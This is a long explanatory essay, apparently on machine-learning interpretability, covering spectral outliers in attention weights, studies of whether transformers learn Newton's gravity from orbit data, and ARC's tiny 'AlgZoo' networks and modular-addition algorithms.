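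In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models from scratch and followed these changes in the attention part of each layer. At the start, the singular values matched the random curve. After 20 billion tokens, a long tail of large values had begun to form. From 100 billion tokens on, there were also isolated outliers and narrow peaks, which no standard formula describes well.

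Attention uses query and key matrices to compute how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, a value matrix for the information it takes from them, and an output matrix to pass on the result. In three language models, Staats and colleagues found that query matrices departed much further from the random curve than output matrices, which stayed fairly close to it. They also ran text through the models and recorded the main patterns in the activity. In one matrix of BERT, an older language model, the directions outside the random curve overlapped with these patterns by more than 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated directions would reach only a little over 0.1. Directions inside the curve overlapped much less, so the outliers do seem to be related to the text.

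### Removing the parts that stand out

A stronger test is to remove the outliers and see what the model can no longer do. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted the largest 1% of directions from the query and key matrices in nine middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This removed two directions per matrix in each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, fell from 57.8% to 32.7%, while its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. Matched edits in random directions lowered the GSM8K score by 2.6 points.

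The errors give some idea of what these directions do. After the deletion, attention to the relevant words fell by 18 percentage points, and the model more often assigned a number to the wrong person or thing. It also got worse at working out which earlier word a pronoun or name refers to in long texts. This clue about how the model works came from the weights. But Shihab and colleagues caution that the chain from weights to attention to errors is partly descriptive, and that deletions in other parts of the model also did a lot of damage.

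In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the learned part from the random part in eleven models by counting every singular value above the Marchenko–Pastur edge as learned. In LLaMA-2-7B, they counted an average of 1,519 out of 4,096 for each query matrix. This is probably far too high. The edge depends on the strength of the random part, which they estimate with a formula they call approximate. For a square matrix, the estimate is too low by a factor of about three. If they used the standard formula for the edge itself, their method would count about 1,290 singular values as learned in a completely random matrix of the same size.

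The removal experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Deleting everything above the edge brought Mistral-7B close to chance on three tests, but it removed about a third of the singular values in the attention matrices, including all the largest ones. Deleting an equal number from below the edge lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score by 5 points on a test of everyday situations and by 13 points on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the values deleted from LLaMA-2-7B were much smaller.

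Singular values that look random are not always noise. When Dewage and colleagues deleted 7,013 supposedly random ones from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 66% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Staats and colleagues found something similar in some feed-forward matrices of a Pythia model, where removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more harm than removing tenths from the middle. The outliers are therefore a good place to start looking, but they don't hold all of a model's knowledge.

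Singular values also leave out most of what researchers want to know. Borodin and colleagues gave trained models further training on mathematics, computer code, instructions or ordinary text, and the singular values hardly changed. When they put the old singular values back into the retrained models, the models performed as well as before. The directions did change, and in models with long initial training, some attention heads changed more for mathematics and others more for text. Most of what the models learned about mathematics at this stage must therefore be in the directions. But a direction is a list of numbers, often thousands, and the weights contain no description of what it stands for, so researchers usually try to find out by studying the network's activity on real text.

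## Can a network predict planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity?

A network can apparently predict orbits without learning the law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law. Other researchers have since argued that this was partly because of how the coordinates were encoded, and that the further training may have erased some of what the model had learned.

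### Ellipses and forces

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He also found that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. Anyone who has seen enough of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it and predict where the planet will be next year.

The ellipse doesn't explain the motion, though, and it doesn't help predict what would happen if something changed. Suppose the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. The Earth moves at about √(GM/r), and its escape speed is √(2GM/r). Halving M would lower the escape speed to the Earth's current speed, so the Earth would leave the solar system. This follows from Newton's law but not from the shape of the Earth's present orbit.

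Newton's law also predicts positions, but by a different method. Let r_t be the planet's position now and r_{t−1} its position one step ago. Without gravity the planet would continue in a straight line and reach 2r_t − r_{t−1}. Gravity pulls it off that line by about aΔt², where Δt is the length of the step and a is the acceleration toward the Sun:

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + aΔt²

Repeating this with small enough steps produces Kepler's ellipse, even though the calculation doesn't assume one. It needs only two past positions and the star's mass, whereas fitting an ellipse gets easier as more of the orbit is seen. Since both methods give the right positions, accurate predictions can't show which one a network uses.

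### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. The simulated planets did not attract one another. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, as in a language model. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

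The transformer's R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.) Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position for predictions one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller for predictions a hundred steps ahead.

To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers developed a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of pattern a learner tends to adopt when the data fit several. For example, one student might continue the series 1, 2, 4 with 8, and another with 7. Both answers fit, but the first shows that the student is doubling each number, and the second that the student is adding 1, then 2, then 3.

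In Newtonian mechanics, the future motion of a planet and its star depends on their state, which consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. To test the transformer in the same way, Vafa and colleagues invented a quantity that depends only on this state. They fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the transformer on 100 examples of the quantity, then had it predict the quantity for other orbits. They did this for 100 invented quantities, using a fresh copy each time.

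A learner that uses Newton's state should give similar answers for planets in similar states, whatever quantity it predicts. The researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

The comparison may be a little unfair, because the state includes the planet's own mass. A planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration, so you can infer almost nothing about its mass from its orbit. But Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move visibly and the ratio of their masses can be inferred from their motion. The results were still poor, even in an easier version of the test in which they gave the model two values from each orbit before asking for the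 rest.

### Five wrong laws

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the force at the other points badly. Mass does not explain these errors, because the researchers had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits data, to find the law its predictions followed. The program starts with simple formulas, changes and recombines them, and keeps those that fit well for their length. It might start with m₁/r, multiply by m₂ and divide by r again because each change reduces the error, and stop at m₁m₂/r² because longer formulas hardly fit better. The search can be enormous, since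 ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten.

Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each. They got a different formula every time, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. When they used the oracle's predictions instead, the search found the correct law all five times.

They call the five samples "galaxies" and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each. This probably reads too much into the formulas. All five samples are random draws from one test set, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions. Three of the five formulas are the cosine of a sine or cosine, which always lies between 0.54 and 1, but the true forces varied far more widely, since the planets' masses alone varied by a factor of up to 10,000. More likely, the predictions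 followed no short formula, and the search returned a different bad fit each time. The formulas are still evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law, but they don't show that it had learned a different law for each sample.

### Othello and general language models

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, each given only as a list of moves. The networks' first choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time.

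In the inductive bias probe, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating move lists alike when they led to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer also scored 0.70 on the first measure, but 0.84 on the second. The trained networks tended to treat boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but the legal moves right. Training had rewarded only legal moves, so the network didn't need to track the rest of the board, just as an astronomer can predict a planet's position without knowing the forces on it.

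However, the probe seems to miss much of what the transformer learned about the board from the games. When Vafa and colleagues trained the same transformer to tell which player had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy, while an untrained one reached 75%. Still, across the five kinds of network, better probe scores went with better results on such tasks.

An appendix describes a small test of three general language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not identify the values as forces. In one example, the value at (−26.06, −7.01) was 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the star is 728.3 there and 656.5 at the last point in the list, so by the inverse-square law the last value should be 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3/656.5, or about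 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression confirmed this. All three had surely read about Newton's law many times, so they knew the law but failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

Newer benchmarks make recall less useful. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes simulators whose hidden equations are newly altered versions of published formulas. Current models show some ability to discover such laws but are not reliable, and they often fail to choose the best formula they have proposed. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model runs its own experiments in a simulated world with an unknown force law. It then submits a program that predicts motion and a written explanation, which are graded separately, so a model that only fits curves would not get full marks.

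In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explained that the team was asking only whether AI had already got from good predictions to a world model ("have they done it so far?"), not whether it ever could. A world model is an internal representation of a system's state and rules.

### How the coordinates were coded

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The transformer has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues searched the trained model that Vafa's team had released for a direction in these lists along which the bins line up in the right order. The best direction had an R²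 of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit represented this way became four blurry clouds.

They argue that a model can't compute a force that depends on distance if it has no accurate map of space. They acknowledge that the map may exist in a more complicated form, and the model's near-perfect predictions suggest that its later layers somehow make up for the poor map. Using more bins makes the map harder to learn. In simpler experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

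Rough arithmetic suggests that the bins are also too wide to show gravity's effect clearly from one week to the next. Each bin is 100/7,000, or 0.0143, astronomical units wide (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). In a week, gravity pulls the Earth off its straight line by aΔt², which is about 0.0145 astronomical units, or one bin. At Neptune's distance the pull is 900 times weaker. A few neighbouring weekly positions therefore contain very little information about the force, and the transformer can do better by fitting a curve to a long stretch of the orbit.

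Vafa and colleagues had also tried coordinates without bins, but they worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors in each predicted position fed into the next prediction and grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away. They fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every data size they tried. Their problem was simpler than Vafa's, with one planet, one step length and a star of fixed mass.

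Even then, the network did not use Newton's method by default. Liu and colleagues tested it with linear probes, which are simple models fitted to a network's internal activity to see whether a quantity can be read from it. When the network could use 100 past positions, the probes' R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation, but only about 0.9 for the forces. When it could use just two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

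The network with 100 positions was also better at predicting far ahead, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Yet its activity contained less precise forces than the other network's. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that accurate predictions don't show that a network has learned the law.

I would be wrong to credit the two-position network with too much, however.

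Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Vafa's data would have required a third, because the star's mass varied and two positions don't show how strongly the star pulls. A network that correctly predicts the third position from two others has almost computed the force already, since subtracting the straight-line position from the prediction leaves aΔt², and a linear probe could do that subtraction. The strength of the force is better evidence, because it is not a simple sum or difference of positions.

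In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but changed the training. In one version, the transformer also had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which is mass times distance times sideways speed. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's equal-area rule. Over five training runs, the added task reduced the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units.

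Another version had a built-in component for the relative positions and motions of the bodies. It cut the position error from 0.20 to 0.06, but the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drifted more than before. After fine-tuning, the agreement between predicted and true force directions was only 0.34 for the plain model and 0.54 for the best version, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Training design matters outside physics too. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds with simple rules, for example that a step right undoes a step left. A network that has seen "left" lead from place 2 to place 1 should infer that "right" leads from 1 to 2. Networks trained to predict each next state got under 1% of such cases right. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, so that networks had to combine two steps, the average was 96%.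 They also fine-tuned language models on articles about family trees and similar relations. On rules such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", these models scored 0% with the first method and 81% with the second. Neither method taught networks that repeating one action a fixed number of times can lead back to the start.

### Does fine-tuning erase what a model has learned?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a test that relies on it may damage what it measures. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and used a linear probe to read the force from the unchanged model. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91. After fine-tuning, the model's own force predictions correlated with it at only 0.05. For Jupiter the correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun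 were pushing the planet away.

After fine-tuning, speed and distance were harder to read from the units that had changed most, but mass was not. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the mass of our Sun. The narrow data could explain the failure on our solar system, but not the five wrong formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained using stars of many different masses.

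Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova, which the networks predicted badly. The linear probe recovered the gas's internal energy with a correlation of only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71, apparently because the model learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

Internò and colleagues also overstate their result when they report recovering the inverse-square law from the unchanged model. Their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and in a simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and its errors for Uranus were around 70%. The unchanged model clearly contained more information about forces than Vafa's test suggested, but whether it contained the law is doubtful.

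A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the quantity. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a probe can't show which of several readable quantities a model relies on. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) found that even untrained networks can contain quantities that correlate with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. Bao's formulas were more flexible than a linear probe, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.91 for orbits. Still, an untrained transformer would have been a useful check for orbits, and Internò and colleagues don't list one among their controls.

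Bao's main experiment used networks trained on video of a swinging pendulum, without any physical labels. Bao searched their internal activity for a quantity that stays constant within each video but differs between videos. In three trained networks, the search found such a quantity, and it correlated at about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy. In networks trained on a pendulum that gradually loses energy, the search found nothing comparable.

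This quantity should have stayed constant, but it drifted when the networks predicted further ahead without new images. When Bao corrected the drift at every step, the prediction error fell by 2.9% to 3.5%. Similar corrections based on random quantities usually increased the error, by a median of 54%. This suggests that the energy-like quantity contributes to the networks' predictions, which a correlation alone could not show. But the effect is small, and in one of the three networks some random corrections worked better.

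### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did get the law of gravity out of a network, but they put a lot of physics in first. They used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. (NASA computes these positions with a model that already includes gravity, so the data are much cleaner than Kepler's were.)

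For each pair of bodies, a small network computed a force from their relative position and an adjustable number for each body. Following Newton's laws of motion, the program made the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, then divided the total force on each body by its adjustable number to get its acceleration. That number therefore acted as the body's mass. Training adjusted these masses and the network's weights until the accelerations matched the data. The main thing left to discover was how the force depends on mass and distance.

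Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to 500 of the network's forces. The program tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's, G m₁m₂/r². When they replaced the network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network did. Some masses, such as those of Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, stayed hard to estimate because a body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on others.

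In this case a network did lead to insight into its subject. It helped that one part of the network computed only forces, so the researchers knew where to apply symbolic regression. Vafa's transformer has no such part. Lemos and colleagues say that the result depended on the physics they built in and on choices such as measuring distance on a logarithmic scale.

They also knew what they were looking for, as did nearly everyone else who ran these experiments. Liu and colleagues admit that having to know this in advance is a limitation of probes. If they had tested only for forces, they would have found that the network with 100 positions represented them imprecisely, and they would have missed the ellipses. A network that described orbits in a third way that no physicist had thought of might have done badly on both tests. Bao's search is less restricted because it looks for any quantity that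 stays constant, but it still assumes that such a quantity exists.

Symbolic regression can return a formula that nobody suggested. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), an earlier version of Lemos's method produced a new formula for predicting the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. This is a modest but real example of people learning something about a subject from a network. Coveney and Highfield could reasonably reply that it supports their case for combining AI with physics, because the researchers designed the network to make such formulas easier to extract.

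## Is a large number of parameters what makes a network hard to understand?

Having many parameters does not seem to be what makes a network hard to understand. Researchers have found a compact algorithm in a network with about 227,000 parameters, yet nobody has fully explained another with only 432. This is partly because researchers applied a much stricter standard of explanation to the smaller network.

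### Finding the second-largest number

The 432-parameter network comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for mechanistic interpretability. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, the answer is the third position.

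These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and carry the values of their hidden units from each step to the next. If h is the list of hidden values and x is the next number, each step computes

new h = ReLU(A h + B x)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The hidden values start at zero. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position, C h, and the highest score is its answer. The grids A, B and C contain all the weights. With two hidden units and lists of two numbers, A has four weights, B has two and C has four, which makes ten.

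### A network with ten weights

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's trained ten-weight network picks the wrong number in about one of every 13,000 random pairs. ARC also built a version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1, which makes it easier to see how such a network can work.

Suppose the list is 5, 3. Unit 1 receives the first number and unit 2 receives its negative, so after ReLU they hold 5 and 0. At the second step, the connections between the units contribute −5 to unit 1 and +5 to unit 2, while the new number adds 3 to unit 1 and subtracts 3 from unit 2. The results are −2 and 2, which become 0 and 2 after ReLU. The score for the first position is unit 1 minus unit 2, which is −2, and the score for the second position is the opposite, +2. The network picks the second position, where the 3 is. For any two numbers a and b, the units hold b − a and a −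 b just before the last ReLU, so only unit 1 stays on if a is smaller, and only unit 2 stays on if b is smaller.

The trained weights are less tidy. ARC studied the difference between the two scores, which should be positive when a is larger than b and negative when a is smaller. If each pair (a, b) is a point in a plane, rays from the origin divide the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference is pa − qb for positive constants p and q. Four wedges lie entirely on one side of the line a = b, and there ARC only had to check which of p and q was larger to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line, so p and q must be nearly equal for the network to change its answer in the right place, and they differ by about one part in 2,048.

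The error rate follows from this. The network changes its answer along the line pa = qb, which is tilted from a = b by about 1/4,096 of a radian. It gives wrong answers in the two slivers between these lines, one on each side of the origin, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. Random pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate should be about 1 in 12,900. ARC measured nearly the same rate when it ran the network on examples.

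ARC also scores such explanations with a method called surprise accounting, which measures how unlikely each fact in the explanation is, in bits, and adds up the results. A fact with a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit, and a one-in-2,048 coincidence adds 11. ARC counted 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 bits for comparing p and q in the four easy wedges, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities, for a total of about 40. ARC claims full understanding only if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization used to select the weights.

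Nobody knows that number exactly, and ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly" matches it. The weights set an upper limit, which would be 320 bits for ten 32-bit numbers. So the claim that people fully understand even this network is partly a judgment call.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four hidden units and 32 weights, takes lists of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region separately would have been too inefficient to count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network, and it used the analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

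The 432-weight network has 16 hidden units, reads lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC could no longer go through them. At 32 bits each, the weights take up less than 14,000 bits, so an explanation that used one bit per region would be longer than the weights if there were 14,000 regions.

ARC instead looked for units with recognisable jobs. Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds approximately how much the latest number exceeds it. For a list that starts 3, 5, 4, units 2 and 4 hold 0 and 3 after the first number, 3 and 2 after the second, and 5 and 0 after the third. Their sum is always the largest number so far.

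Units 1, 6 and 7 compare the latest number with that maximum, and units 1 and 6 each leave out one recent number. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. It has 22 hidden units and, by the same count, 726 weights, though many may be zero. It is larger and more accurate than the trained network, and people understand it because they designed it.

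But ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to those in the hand-built one. Eleven of the 16 units remained unexplained, and most of them have many strong connections. The descriptions of the other five are approximations, and ARC has not worked out how much the errors in them matter.

Readers made some progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One fit the activity of four units, with an R² of 0.992, using a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another, Keane, found that the network is right every time if all the numbers except the two largest are set to zero, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight.

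Keane also found that the hidden values move along a spiral with each step, and that the output weights turn the angle on this spiral into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden values indicates whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close but would need to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which units are on at each step, which reduces much of the calculation to ordinary matrix multiplication. No complete explanation seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

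### How strict is ARC's standard?

Running the 432-weight network on ten thousand random lists would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points in well under a second. ARC wants an equally good estimate that takes the same amount of computing but comes from reasoning about the weights. It would consider achieving this for the 432-weight network "a major research breakthrough".

The goal is this demanding because a sample can miss rare but dangerous behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC explains that a mechanistic estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The researcher also admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

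This is much stricter than the usual requirement for a mechanism, which is to know the parts, what each does and how they work together. A doctor can know how the heart pumps blood without being able to calculate how often it will fail. By the usual standard, Keane's spiral is already a fair part of an explanation. ARC's standard also allows explanations that people couldn't follow, and ARC says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

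Even by ARC's standard, the number of weights is not the main obstacle. ARC's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calculates the average outputs of networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 328,000 weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of values after each layer. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to ARC's theory, this advantage grows as the layers get wider, so more weights can help.

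These networks, however, were untrained and had random weights. With many random weights, the values in each layer come close to a bell curve, and small corrections are enough. Training can create patterns for which those corrections no longer work. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have organised a contest on random networks because they consider trained ones "remarkably hard". They also say that ARC's current methods fail in deeper networks. So the difficulty seems to come from what training puts into the weights and from the number of layers.

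### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Modular addition works like a clock, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition on a clock with 113 hours. Its layer sizes give a total of about 227,000 parameters.

They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which is about 59 parameters for every example. That is a data-to-parameter ratio of 0.017, far into what Hansen and Succi call the overfitting regime. The network did overfit at first, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. In these experiments it happened only with regularization, such as a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero.

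Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. More precisely, it stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add two numbers it has to add their angles, which it can do with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A similar rule holds for the sine. The network's score for a possible answer c at frequency k is then cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct. At any one frequency, some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. Adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores lower at others.

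This formula, with five fitted coefficients, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed everything else, it did slightly better than the intact network. This is strong evidence for the formula, and it shows that people can sometimes find a short explanation for hundreds of thousands of fitted weights. The explanation would not satisfy ARC, because much of it comes from observing the network's activity and the formula leaves 5% of the variation unexplained.

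The task itself probably made the modular addition network easier to understand. Modular addition has a symmetry, since moving every number one hour around the clock leaves the structure of the problem unchanged, and mathematicians have long used sines and cosines for such problems. Small networks of this kind are not known to learn an equally neat solution for finding the second-largest number.

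Even with a symmetrical task, researchers need to find the right description. Networks also learn modular multiplication, but their weights seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers had thought the algorithm was different and less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the weights looked this way because they had been analyzed with the mathematics of addition. Every number from 1 to 6, for example, is a power of 3 on a seven-hour clock, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the same weights turn out to use only a few frequencies, as in addition.

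### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task may use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. One had ordinary attention and seemed to add angles as in Nanda's network, a method they call the Clock. The other had fixed attention, which makes it hard to multiply cosines and sines, and seemed to use another method, the Pizza.

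The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. A network can therefore find the sum from the direction of the midpoint, which is like knowing which slice of a pizza the point is in. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong's Pizza network was right only 32.8% of the time with a single circle, but 91.4% with three.

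When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, they saw sharp switches between the two methods and found some networks that used neither. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, but the Clock formula also accounted for about 75%. So a formula can fit a network's outputs fairly well even if the network uses a different method, which is a reason for caution about explanations based mainly on a good fit.

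Researchers disagree about whether the two networks use different methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the trained networks that Zhong's team had released. They grouped the units by frequency and looked at the combined inputs to each group. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed a filled disc, the pattern that midpoints produce. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one method in both networks, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem gives a rule for identifying a number from its remainders.

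Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a good case about the early part of the calculation, but Zhong's team also measured a large difference in the outputs. The Pizza network's score for the correct answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were, while the Clock network's score depended on this much less. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" may depend on how much detail the description includes. It is a little discouraging that researchers still disagreed about such a well-studied network after two years, although all the competing descriptions are short enough to write down.

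### Do larger networks find more different solutions?

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that larger networks trained on the same task reached more similar solutions than smaller ones did. One might expect the reverse, since larger networks have more ways to solve a problem, which would make them harder to explain. Huang and Rajan trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering a value across a delay or keeping track of a position. The 50 networks in each set started from different random weights. They then compared the networks' weights, their internal activity over time, and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training. They accounted for the fact that units can be in any order, which Ganguly and colleagues had not done when comparing fluid networks.

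Wider networks were more alike on all three measures. But to isolate the effect of size, Huang and Rajan held constant how much the networks changed their internal representations during training. Without this control, widening a network usually reduces that change, and networks that change less reach more varied solutions. So the result may not apply to every way of building a larger network.

Harder tasks also led to more similar activity but less similar weights. A researcher who compared only the weights would miss the similarity in activity and conclude that the networks were solving a hard task in many different ways. This is another reason to look for mechanisms in groups of units, as researchers also do in full-size language models. But a solution shared by fifty networks can still be hard to understand.

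### One parameter can hold any dataset

Laurent Boué's one-parameter formula for drawing an elephant relies on a trick that is easiest to see with decimal digits. Suppose someone has measured 52, 17, 80 and 33. They can pack these values into one parameter:

θ = 0.52178033

The third value comes from multiplying θ by 1,000,000, dropping everything after the decimal point and keeping the last two digits. That gives 521,780 and then 80. The same rule, with a different power of 100, returns each of the other values. The rule fits the data perfectly with one parameter, but it predicts 00 for the fifth measurement, whatever the person was measuring.

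Steven Piantadosi in 2018 and Boué in 2019 described a smooth version of this trick. Their formula uses a sine wave. Each time an angle doubles, the parameter's binary digits shift, just as multiplying by 100 shifts the decimal digits here. With enough digits in the parameter, the formula can reproduce any dataset to any accuracy.

Hansen and Succi compare theories by their ratio of data to parameters, but packing more measurements into one parameter can make that ratio as high as anyone likes. A million two-digit measurements packed into one parameter give a ratio of a million. The parameter would need two million digits, though, so the packing saves no digits. Counting digits or bits, as ARC does, avoids this mistake. Physicists know the gravitational constant to only about four digits, and those digits work for every pair of bodies, including pairs nobody has measured.

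### Do equal weights do the same job?

Coveney and Highfield also conclude from their argument about 32-bit numbers that weights that round to the same value are redundant, and that this reduces "the model's ability to learn nuanced patterns".

ARC's hand-built network has ten weights, five equal to +1 and five equal to −1. Weights with the same value can do different jobs because they are in different places, so the network has more than two useful parameters. For example, unit 2 applies a weight of −1 to each incoming number, and another weight of −1 connects unit 1 to itself. Changing the first to +1 gives the two positions equal scores for every pair of positive numbers, so the network gives no answer. Changing only the second to +1 makes the network always pick the first position for such pairs.

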